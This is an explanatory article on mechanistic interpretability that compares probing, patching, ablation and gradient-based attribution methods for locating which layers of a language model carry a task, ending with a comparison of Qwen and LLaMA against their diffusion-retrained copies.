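# Which layers of a language model carry a task: how attribution methods, prompts, circuit size and inference budget change the answer

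## What it means for a layer to carry a task

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal design. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used as a standard test case, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Many of its findings concern depth, such as whether a model does arithmetic or recalls a fact in its early, middle or late layers.

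"Layer 12 does the task" can mean at least four different things, and a layer can easily pass the test for one of them while failing the test for another.

### The residual stream and its graph

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position in the text. Before the first layer, this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then changes the vector using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can come to contain a name from its beginning. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

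What matters for depth is how the components combine. Each one adds its output to the running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any layer the stream is therefore a plain sum:

stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier components

The residual stream is a sum, so the output of a head in layer 2 is still a term in it when an MLP block in layer 20 takes the stream as input, unless a component in between has added the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two layers by "virtual weights", the product of the matrix through which the earlier layer adds its output to the stream and the matrix through which the later layer takes its input from it. This product doesn't depend on the number of layers in between, and if it is close to zero, the later layer takes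 in almost nothing from the earlier one.

A language model is better pictured as a graph, in which every component has an edge to every later component and to the final output, than as an assembly line, in which each layer passes its work to the next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,000 such edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, and it need not occupy neighbouring layers.

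### One prompt and its corrupted twin

The correct continuation of "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a toy to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this kind of sentence a standard test called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They built their sentences from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The circuit they proposed has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some keep later heads from attending to it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

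Most of what goes on inside the model during this sentence has nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John. The text is in English, and a name is a plausible next word; components that handle such matters are active too. To filter them out, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs only in the information that decides the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to do this, and the choice is less innocent than it looks. Applied to the sentence above, they give:

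| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a toy to | John | The answer, and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a toy to | John | The answer only; it still stands first |
| Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a toy to | None | No name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a toy to | None | All names, and no name occurs twice |

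Suppose a head carries only the fact that the first-named person is the answer. It shows up in the experiment when the sentence is corrupted to "Mary and John … Mary", which changes that fact, but not when it is corrupted to "John and Mary … Mary", which leaves the fact the same. If the heads that track position sit at a different depth from the heads that carry names, the two corruptions will give different but equally valid depths for the task.

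The basic experiment on a pair of prompts is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations (the numbers its components produce), then runs it on the other prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the logit difference changes. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer "Mary", while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

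Ablation removes a component's contribution, and here the question is what to put in its place.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant offset, in which case zero is an odd value and not a neutral one.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a reference set of prompts. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In ordinary indirect-object sentences one name always occurs twice, and an average over those would have preserved exactly that fact.
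- Resample ablation substitutes the output from a different prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted twin, this is the same operation as patching from the corrupted run into the clean one.

### Four claims in one sentence

For the Mary-and-John prompt, "layer 12 does the task" can mean any of the following.

- The answer is readable at layer 12. A researcher trains a small classifier, a probe, on the stream after that layer, and the probe can tell "Mary" cases from "John" cases.
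- Restoring layer 12 restores the answer. With the layer's clean output patched in, the corrupted run yields "Mary".
- Removing layer 12 destroys the answer. Without the layer's contribution, the clean run no longer yields "Mary".
- Layer 12 receives much attribution. Patching every edge separately takes a run of the model for each, so researchers often use the gradient to estimate all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, need only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph.

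Readability is the weakest of these. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a tiny network that adds three numbers. One of its internal values is the sum of the first two numbers, and a probe recovers that sum perfectly, but the value's output weight is zero, so changing it doesn't affect the output. In a transformer, whatever a component adds to the residual stream also tends to stay there, so a probe that succeeds at layer 12 may be detecting something that layer 3 added. This is consistent with a case in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), where a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

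Probing can also miss layers that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the model's count even though probes recovered little count information from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

The claims about restoring, removing and attribution are all causal, but redundancy alone can make them disagree. Suppose two heads in a 24-layer model, one in layer 6 and one in layer 12, independently compute the answer "Mary". Their signals have strengths a and b, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is scaled from 0 (the corrupted logit difference) to 1 (the clean one), and either signal alone is enough to produce the clean output: output = min(1, a + b).

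Patching the layer-12 head from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that layer 12 does the task. But removing the same head from the clean run suggests that layer 12 is irrelevant, since the output stays at 1 because the layer-6 head is still there. Both tests give the same results for layer 6. Only removing both heads lowers the output to 0.

Attribution scores also depend on where the gradient is computed. The gradient measures how much the output changes when a signal changes slightly. In the clean run, a + b is 2, well above the ceiling, so a slight change has no effect and both heads score 0. In the corrupted run, each head scores 1. Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two runs gives each head a score of one half.

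It helps to set this beside the opposite arrangement, in which the model needs both signals: output = max(0, a + b − 1).

| Test on one of the two heads | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the stream after layer 12 | Finds the answer | Finds the answer |
| Restore the head in the corrupted run | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 0 |
| Remove the head from the clean run | Output stays at 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |
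| Gradient at the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged between the runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The averaged gradient is the only causal measure here that detects the heads in both arrangements, but also the only one that doesn't distinguish between the arrangements. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about single scores in general, which can be the same for two parts with quite different causal roles.

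*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and works out how common search methods handle them. A gradient taken at the clean run misses both branches of an OR gate. A greedy search, which deletes edges one at a time whenever the deletion does no harm, keeps one branch, and the order of deletion determines which. If the search starts from the later layers, it deletes the layer-12 head, must then keep the layer-6 head, and returns a circuit that lies entirely in layer 6. If it starts from the earlier layers, the circuit lies in layer 12.

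Real models also have this kind of redundancy, though it is less tidy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name only after the usual heads are removed. They also found that GPT-2 small could still do the task without any single MLP block except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. Backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that it makes up for about 70% of the loss, so a removal test would show roughly 30% of a component's contribution.

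The word "layer" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what a layer adds to the stream or to the whole stream after that layer. Layer 9 of the imaginary model does nothing, but a probe on the stream after it still detects the answer, since the layer-6 head has already added it. Patching the whole stream after layer 9, rather than only what layer 9 adds, restores the answer completely.

### What can move the answer, and who needs it

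Researchers have to make a number of choices before they can say at what depth a task lies. Zhang and Nanda (2024) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that there is little consensus even about patching alone. Five of the choices matter most for depth.

The imaginary model illustrates the effect of the scoring method, which includes the measure of success. A metric that records only whether "Mary" ranks first will jump at the layer where "Mary" becomes the top-ranked token, even if the logit difference has been rising steadily for ten layers.

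The unit of analysis can be a whole layer, a component, an edge, a single neuron or a learned feature. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and counting each MLP block as one unit will give a different result from splitting it into thousands of neurons. Prompts also affect the result through the corruption described above, their wording and the choice of examples.

The circuit budget is the number or share of edges or components that the method may keep. If a task's few strongest edges are in late layers and many weaker ones are in early layers, the task will appear to be carried late under a small budget and earlier under a large one. The inference budget is the amount of computation used to produce the answer. Some models refine a text over several denoising steps, generate many tokens before they answer, or run the same layers repeatedly. Layer 12 then runs many times,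 and its second run comes after the first run of layer 24, so a layer's depth no longer determines when it runs.

Knowing which layers carry a task matters for knowledge editing and monitoring, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list among the ways mechanistic understanding could make AI systems safer. Someone who edits a model to change a fact or disable a behaviour needs to know that no second path will still produce the old fact or behaviour, and a successful restoration experiment doesn't establish that. In monitoring, a probe used to detect an unwanted state may pick up information that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that matter only to a probe with features that matter to both the probe and the model's output, and finds that ablating the shared features flips the output far more often.

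If a circuit's depth profile, its distribution over the layers, shifts toward earlier layers after retraining, the model does not necessarily do the task earlier. In the example of the two redundant heads, if retraining weakens the layer-12 signal from 1 to 0.9, removing the layer-6 head now reduces the output by a tenth, while removing the layer-12 head still has no effect. A removal test would place the whole task in layer 6, although both heads still compute the answer and either could nearly produce it alone.

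## How attribution scores become a depth profile

To build a depth profile, researchers usually score every edge with a gradient, because patching each edge separately is slow. They then keep the strongest edges, add up their scores in each layer, and describe the result with an average or a curve. Each step involves a choice that can shift the profile toward earlier or later layers, even when the model stays the same.

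### A straight-line estimate of patching

Take an edge from a component u to a later component v. In the clean run, u sends v a vector e_clean, and in the corrupted run it sends e_corr. Patching this one edge in the clean run gives v the vector e_corr in place of e_clean, which changes a metric M such as the logit difference. M is then a function of the vector on that edge, and near any given point a straight line approximates a smooth function. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

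M(e_corr) ≈ M(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇M(e_clean)

The last term, the attribution score, multiplies the change in the signal by the metric's sensitivity to that signal. If the signal were a single number that fell from 2 to −1, and the metric rose by 0.5 for every unit of signal, the score would be −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 1.5. Real signals are vectors, so the dot product does this multiplication for each entry and adds the results.

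Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, computes this score for every edge. It gets the differences from a forward pass on each of the two prompts, and the gradients from a backward pass from the clean run. One backward pass is enough because each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs. A small change in that sum has the same effect whichever component caused it, so all the edges into v share one gradient.

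In GPT-2 small, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). There is one difference for each sender (the token embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks) and one gradient for each receiving input. Each head has three inputs, the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. Each MLP block has one input, and so does the final output. An edge connects a sender to an input that comes after it, and its score is the sender's difference multiplied by the input's gradient.

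These estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching effects in a small model that completes Python docstrings, and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first as the signal moved toward its corrupted value and then levelled off, so extending the initial slope in a straight line overestimated the effect.

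### When the gradient is flat

The opposite error, scoring an important edge near zero, does more damage. It happens when the metric is flat at the clean run but changes further along, because the gradient at the clean run is then close to zero however much the edge matters. The two redundant heads in layers 6 and 12, whose output was min(1, a + b), are one example. The choice of metric can also cause this error. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's distribution over next tokens is from the normal one. The divergence is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and EAP scores every edge at zero. Syed and colleagues had to use task-specific metrics for this reason.

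Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, an older technique for crediting a network's output to its inputs. EAP-IG averages the gradient over m points on the straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, then

score(u→v) = (u_corr − u_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

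where ∇_v is the gradient at the input of v. With m = 1 the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. The points in between are blends of two embeddings, say 40% "John" and 60% "Mary", which don't correspond to any text.

Suppose the signals of the two redundant heads grow in proportion to the clean prompt's share of the blend. With m = 5, the points lie at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way to the clean prompt. At the first two points, a + b is 0.4 and 0.8, which is below the ceiling, so the gradient is 1. At the other three, a + b is above it, so the gradient is 0. Each head therefore gets an average gradient of 2/5, compared with 0 from EAP and 1/2 from an exact average.

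Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also use EAP-IG with five points, but their sum runs from k = 0 to m − 1, so the points lie at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. These points include the corrupted prompt and leave out the clean one. The redundant heads therefore get 3/5 instead of the 2/5 they get with the points of Hanna and colleagues. If the model needs both heads, they get 2/5 with Li and Subramani's points and 3/5 with those of Hanna and colleagues. In a model with a redundant pair in its early layers and a jointly necessary pair in its late layers, Hanna and colleagues' points would tilt the profile late, while Li and Subramani's would tilt it early. The gap shrinks as m grows. Despite the method's name, Li and Subramani score whole components rather than edges, taking the gradient at each component's own output.

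Five is well below the usual advice for integrated gradients, which is to use 20 to 300 points to bring the sum within 5% of the true integral. Hanna and colleagues tried values of m from 2 to 50 on three tasks and found that every value above 2 gave similarly faithful circuits, meaning that the circuits alone reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well. They chose 5 to leave a margin. One of their explanations is that clean and corrupted prompts are much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as the starting point in vision. The other is that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits. In support of the second explanation, averaging the gradients at the two endpoints did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

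The sixth task was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. It shows how a flawed score can distort a depth profile. EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP underrated the edge from the token embedding to the MLP block in layer 0, at the very bottom of the model. The other methods all scored this edge highly, and hardly anything later in the network works properly without it.

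EAP-IG is better at identifying important edges than at estimating the size of their effects. Its scores correlate more strongly with real patching effects than EAP's do (above 0.8 on every task), and its top edges, up to about 50, agree better than EAP's with those that real patching selects. But Hanna and colleagues found that both methods made large errors in estimating effect sizes, and EAP-IG's weren't consistently smaller. These errors matter for depth because an attribution-weighted average uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

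One variant, from Marks and colleagues (2024), interpolates each component's activation instead of the prompt. It gives similar results but takes longer the deeper the model is. Another variant, conductance-based attribution, follows the path that an activation actually takes between the two runs.

### Changing the gradient itself

Relevance patching (RelP) takes a different approach to the same problem. Li and Subramani, who adopt it from work by Jafari and colleagues (2025), give the score of a component c as

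score(c) = (c_clean − c_corr) · ∇_c M_rep(corrupted prompt)

M_rep is the same metric, computed through a replacement model. This model produces exactly the same values as the original on a forward pass, but treats certain quantities as constants on the backward pass. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with five for EAP-IG.

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP changes in the backward pass |
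|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the stream by its overall size | Holds the size constant |
| Attention | Averages the values, weighted by the attention pattern | Holds the pattern constant |
| Activation function | σ(u), a curve applied to each neuron | Replaces the local slope with the ratio σ(u)/u |
| Gated MLP | Multiplies σ(u) by a second signal v | Halves the gradient through the product |

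RelP's rule for activation functions deals with flat gradients. Many recent models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input u by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with u. The slope of SiLU is zero near u = −1.28, so an ordinary gradient gives the neuron no credit there, even though its output isn't zero. RelP instead uses the function's output divided by its input, which is about 0.22 at that point.

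The half rule corrects for double counting in gated MLPs, where both factors of a product come from the same input. If the factors are 3 and 4, their gradients are 4 and 3, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 + 12 = 24, twice the actual output. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 12. This matters for a depth profile because, without the correction, the excess would double at each gated MLP along a path and inflate the scores of the earliest components most.

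RelP holds the attention pattern constant, so gradients flow into a head only through its values. A component that affects the answer solely by changing where later heads attend therefore scores zero. The Mary-and-John circuit contains heads with roughly this role, which keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. Such heads come before the heads they affect, so holding the pattern constant could shift a RelP profile toward later layers. Li and Subramani find that EAP-IG draws more on early layers than RelP does, though their experiment doesn't isolate this as the cause.

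The two methods also take their gradients at different prompts. EAP uses the clean prompt and estimates the harm from corrupting a signal, while RelP, as Li and Subramani run it, uses the corrupted prompt and estimates the benefit of restoring one. When components are redundant, the harm and the benefit differ even if both are measured exactly.

### Which edges stay

Some edges have positive scores and others have negative scores, because some components work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, which keeps both kinds. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better on the task, but it would leave out components that are part of the model's behaviour. It would also change the depth profile if the opposing and supporting components were at different depths. Similarly, an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half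 can average to zero, unless the researcher takes absolute values before averaging.

Li and Subramani select the top K% of components separately for each of 1,000 prompts, instead of averaging the scores, and keep the components that appear in at least a share P of these selections. With K = 10 and P = 50%, a component has to be in the top tenth for at least half of the prompts. This rule drops a component with a very high score on only a few prompts but keeps one with a moderate score on most of them.

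With edges there is a further complication, since the selected ones may not connect. Here is a model with three components, A in layer 1, B in layer 6 and C in layer 7:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Embedding → A | 5 |
| B → output | 4 |
| C → output | 3 |
| Embedding → C | 2 |
| A → B | 1 |

The simplest method, which Syed and colleagues use, keeps the n edges with the highest scores. For n = 3, these are the first three in the table. But then A has no outgoing edges, and B and C receive nothing from the prompt. A component without incoming edges gets only corrupted signals, so including it in the circuit makes no difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune every component that lacks incoming or outgoing edges, and repeat this until no such components remain. In this example, pruning removes the whole circuit. It also removed the whole of EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement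 at 100 and 200 edges.

To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the strongest edge leading into a node already in the circuit. In the example, the first three edges it adds are B → output, C → output and embedding → C. B still has no incoming edge, so pruning removes it and leaves a circuit entirely in layer 7. Adding a fourth edge, A → B, doesn't change this, because A has no incoming edge yet. Layers 1 and 6 appear only when the search adds the fifth edge, which leads into layer 1. This edge is the strongest of all, but it enters last because the search has to add the weak edge A → B before it can reach it.

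Greedy search gave more faithful circuits than the top-n method in Hanna and colleagues' tests. At small budgets, though, a search from the output can favour late layers, as it does here. The search could instead start from the embedding, which would guarantee that every component has an input, but not that it has a path to the model's output. Finding the best connected subgraph exactly is probably infeasible for a graph this size.

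Pruning can also leave circuits of different sizes when methods start with the same number of edges. Starting from 1,000 edges for subject–verb agreement, EAP had 807 left after pruning, EAP-IG had 916, and EAP-IG with KL divergence had 970. Norm-based tracing, which ranks edges by the size of the vectors they carry and uses no gradient, also requires a cut-off.

### Adding up over token positions

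A component runs at every token of the prompt, but so far each component has had a single score. Li and Subramani compute it by summing over positions, which is standard practice, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a component in layer 2 scores +3 at the repeated name and −3 at the last token, and another in layer 9 scores +2 at the last token, the sums are 0 and 2, so the profile consists of layer 9 alone. If the researcher takes the absolute value at each position before summing, layer 2 has 6 and layer 9 has 2, and the average depth falls from 9 to (6 × 2 + 2 × 9)/8 = 3.75.

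Even without cancellation, a sum over token positions doesn't show where in the prompt a layer matters. For example, layer 2 may matter only at the names and layer 9 only at the last token. In that case, the claim that the task moves from early to late layers also implies that information moves along the sentence.

In most language models, positions before the first token that differs between the two prompts can't contribute to the profile. These models attend only backwards, so the activations at those positions are identical in both runs and every score there is zero, whatever the gradient. If the corrupted version of the Mary-and-John sentence changes only the second "John", the profile leaves out the model's processing of the opening "Mary and John", although the model couldn't answer without that processing. In a model that attends in both directions, changing the later name can also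 alter the activations at the earlier names, which can then receive attribution. This is one reason the two kinds of model may get different depth profiles.

Position-aware attribution scores each edge separately at every position and selects from this longer list. This prevents scores at different positions from cancelling, and the resulting circuit shows which components matter and at which positions. However, a sentence of 15 tokens turns GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges into nearly half a million, so a limit of 1,000 edges is not comparable between the two methods. Prompts also rarely line up. The repeated name may be the ninth token in one sentence and the twelfth in another, so before averaging over prompts, the researcher has to label the tokens by role, such as "first name", "repeated name" and "last token", and match scores by these labels. This is easy for sentences built from a template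 but much harder for ordinary text, where the choice of labels can also affect the result.

### From edges to layers

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reduce the selected edges to a single depth. They keep the 1,000 edges with the greatest absolute EAP-IG scores, which they treat as a summary of the strongest attribution and not as a complete circuit. They then compute three quantities:

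s(v) = scores of the kept edges into v + scores of the kept edges out of v

A_l = sum of s(v) over all components v in layer l

centre of gravity = Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l

The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by attribution. Dividing it by the number of the last layer gives a relative depth between 0 and 1.

An edge from layer 3 to layer 20 counts in both layers under this definition. Counting each edge at only one end would shift the centre for reasons unrelated to the task, because late components have many edges coming in and few going out, and early ones have the reverse. If every edge in GPT-2 small had the same score, counting each edge at both ends would put the centre at 5.5, the exact middle of layers 0 to 11. Counting edges only where they arrive would put it at 7.6, and counting them only where they start would put it at 3.4.

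The embedding and the final output don't belong to any layer, so a depth profile also needs a rule for how to count them. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 21 of the 30 strongest edges that Kong and colleagues list for the Mary-and-John task end at the output. Counting the output as a 29th layer would move the profile's centre noticeably later than leaving it out.

Negative scores can also put the average layer outside the model. Kong and colleagues select edges by absolute value, but the formula for s(v) has no absolute values, so the weights can be negative. With weights of +5 in layer 1 and −3 in layer 7, the average is (5 − 21)/2 = −8. Taking absolute values keeps the average within the model, but it adds together components that support the answer and components that oppose it.

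Li and Subramani plot the share of a circuit's components that lie at or before each relative depth. If the circuit is concentrated in early layers, the curve rises steeply on the left. Every component counts equally, so a head that only just qualified for the circuit counts as much as the strongest one. The same kind of curve can also show the cumulative share of attribution, and the two curves can differ greatly.

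### A worked example

A hypothetical model has layers 0 to 7. With a small budget, its circuit has an attribution of 6 in layer 1 and 4 in layer 2. With a larger budget, the circuit keeps these scores and gains 1 in each of layers 3 to 7. A third circuit has 5 in layer 1, 5 in layer 7 and nothing in between. The table gives the attribution in each layer, with the cumulative share in brackets.

| Layer | Small budget | Larger budget | Two clusters |
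|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 1 | 6 (60%) | 6 (40%) | 5 (50%) |
| 2 | 4 (100%) | 4 (67%) | 0 (50%) |
| 3 | 0 (100%) | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| 4 | 0 (100%) | 1 (80%) | 0 (50%) |
| 5 | 0 (100%) | 1 (87%) | 0 (50%) |
| 6 | 0 (100%) | 1 (93%) | 0 (50%) |
| 7 | 0 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Centre of gravity | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Relative depth of the centre | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

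For the small budget, the centre is (6 × 1 + 4 × 2)/10 = 1.4. The five extra layers add 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 25 to the numerator and 5 to the denominator, so the centre for the larger budget is 39/15 = 2.6. The model and its edge scores are the same in both cases, and only the cut-off differs. Someone who applied the small budget to one model and the larger budget to an identical copy would still report that the task is centred 1.2 layers later in the copy.

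The shift would be even larger if every component counted equally instead of being weighted by its attribution. If the attribution in each layer comes from a single component, the small circuit has two components with an average depth of 1.5, and the larger one has seven with an average depth of 4. A cumulative curve of component counts would rise in a nearly straight line from layer 1 to layer 7, making the task look evenly spread over the network, although two thirds of the attribution is still in layers 1 and 2.

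The centre of gravity can be calculated from the attribution curve by adding up, for each layer except the last, the share of attribution that lies in later layers. For the small budget, 100% of attribution lies after layer 0 and 40% after layer 1, so the centre is 1.4. Many different curves have the same centre, so the curve can't be calculated from the centre alone.

In the third circuit the centre is (5 × 1 + 5 × 7)/10 = 4, a layer with no attribution. This is visible in the curve, which jumps to 50% at layer 1, stays flat for five layers and jumps again at layer 7. Because Kong and colleagues' definition counts an edge at both ends, a single edge with a score of 5 from layer 1 to layer 7 is enough to produce this profile. A researcher who ablated layer 4's components because of the average would not touch the circuit.

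## Two language models before and after retraining for diffusion

Kong and colleagues used their centre-of-gravity formula, described in the last section, to compare two ordinary language models with copies that other researchers had retrained to generate text by diffusion, a method that fills in many tokens at once. Each copy has the same number of layers, heads and MLP blocks as its original, so their depth profiles are easier to compare than those of unrelated models. The centre of gravity fell by almost 12 layers in both pairs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but it didn't on the Mary-and-John task.

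### How masked diffusion works

An ordinary (autoregressive) language model generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again to generate the next. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of mask tokens, which are placeholders for unknown tokens. In each denoising step, the whole text passes through all the layers once and the model predicts every masked token. The sampling program keeps some of these predictions and leaves the rest masked for the next step.

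Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, describe how to train such a model. They draw a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mask each token of a text with probability t. The model has to predict the original tokens x_n from the partly masked text x_t, and training minimises the average of

w(t) · Σ −log p(x_n | x_t), summed over the masked positions n

In the simplest version, w(t) = 1/t. If t is 0.1, about 100 tokens in a text of 1,000 are masks, and each counts ten times. If t is 0.5, about 500 are masks, and each counts twice. Every noise level therefore has the same total weight on average. Ye and colleagues refine this by giving a masked token more weight when visible tokens are near it.

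A masked diffusion model attends in both directions, so it can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained one such model, LLaDA, from scratch. Converting an existing model takes less compute. Ye and colleagues made Dream by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 580 billion more tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion it had already been trained on. DiffuLLaMA was made from Meta's LLaMA in a similar way, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025).

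Dream keeps the autoregressive convention, in which the vector at position i predicts the token at position i + 1, and this helps to preserve the original model's computation. Most diffusion models instead predict a masked token from the vector at its own position. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes reconciling the two conventions as a key ingredient in converting autoregressive models to diffusion.

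The number of denoising steps is an inference budget. To produce a 12-token answer, a diffusion model can fill in one token in each of 12 steps, or four tokens in each of three steps. Taking fewer steps is faster but usually gives worse text.

Running the model in several steps also makes depth harder to interpret, because the early layers run again after the late ones. Suppose that in the first step the late layers compute that the answer to a puzzle needs a multiplication sign. The sampling program writes the sign into the text, and the early layers process it with the rest of the input in the second step. The early layers could then receive high attribution for passing on the late layers' result. Autoregressive models also reuse their own output, but only one token at a time and from left to right.

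### Two pairs, four tasks and 1,000 edges

The pairs are Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Each model has about seven billion parameters. Kong and colleagues gave them four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that occurs only once | "Mary and John … John gave a toy to" → Mary |
| Greater-Than | Complete a year so that it is later than an earlier one | "from 1732 to 17…" → any number above 32 |
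| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | 3, 5 and 20 make 35 → 20 + 3 × 5 |
| Semantic infilling | Fill a gap so that it fits the text on both sides | "She opened the … and read the first page" |

They call the first two tasks prefix-dominant, because the preceding text is enough to solve them, and the other two globally constrained. They hypothesise that a retrained model can keep its old circuits for prefix-dominant tasks but has to reorganise them when earlier and later parts of an answer depend on each other.

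To check this grouping, they used Dream to estimate the uncertainty (entropy) about a token twice, once from the text before it and once from the text on both sides. The first estimate minus the second is positive if seeing both sides reduces the uncertainty. This difference was 0.42 for Countdown (95% interval 0.35 to 0.49) and 0.60 for infilling (0.20 to 1.03), but −0.75 for indirect object identification and −0.80 for Greater-Than.

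The negative values must come from how Dream behaves on incomplete text or on these particular prompts, because more information can't increase the average uncertainty of an ideal predictor. The figures are better evidence that the grouping describes Dream, itself one of the models under study, than that it describes the tasks.

For each pair and task, the comparison uses 500 prompts that both models solve. This avoids comparing a model that succeeds with one that fails, but it is a very strict requirement for Countdown. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 6.2% of Countdown problems and Dream solved 16.0%. At those rates, at most one problem in 16 would qualify, so finding 500 would take more than 8,000 problems. The version of Countdown that Kong and colleagues used may well be easier. Even so, their prompts include only problems that Qwen could already solve, so the results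 don't show which layers Dream uses for the problems it learned to solve during retraining.

The researchers computed EAP-IG scores for the diffusion models at each denoising step and combined them. They kept 1,000 edges for each model. Qwen2.5-7B has about 936,000 edges and LLaMA-2-7B about 1.59 million, by the counting rule that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, so they kept about 0.11% of the edges in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06% in LLaMA-2-7B. The kept edges had a reported faithfulness of 0.6, where 1 would mean that these edges alone reproduced the full model's behaviour.

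### The centres move on two tasks

| Task | Qwen → Dream | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 13.7 → 3.8 | Much earlier |
| Greater-Than | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| Indirect object identification | 17.5 → 20.4 | No consistent move to early layers |

Dream's centre for Countdown is 11.7 layers earlier than Qwen's, and DiffuLLaMA's is 11.8 layers earlier than LLaMA's. This agreement is the best evidence in the study because the two pairs differ in original model, training data and diffusion training recipe.

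Kong and colleagues also measured how many of the kept edges the two models in each pair share. For Qwen and Dream, the Jaccard overlap is 0.193 on indirect object identification and 0.008 on Countdown. Since each set has 1,000 edges, the two models share about 324 edges on the first task and 16 on the second.

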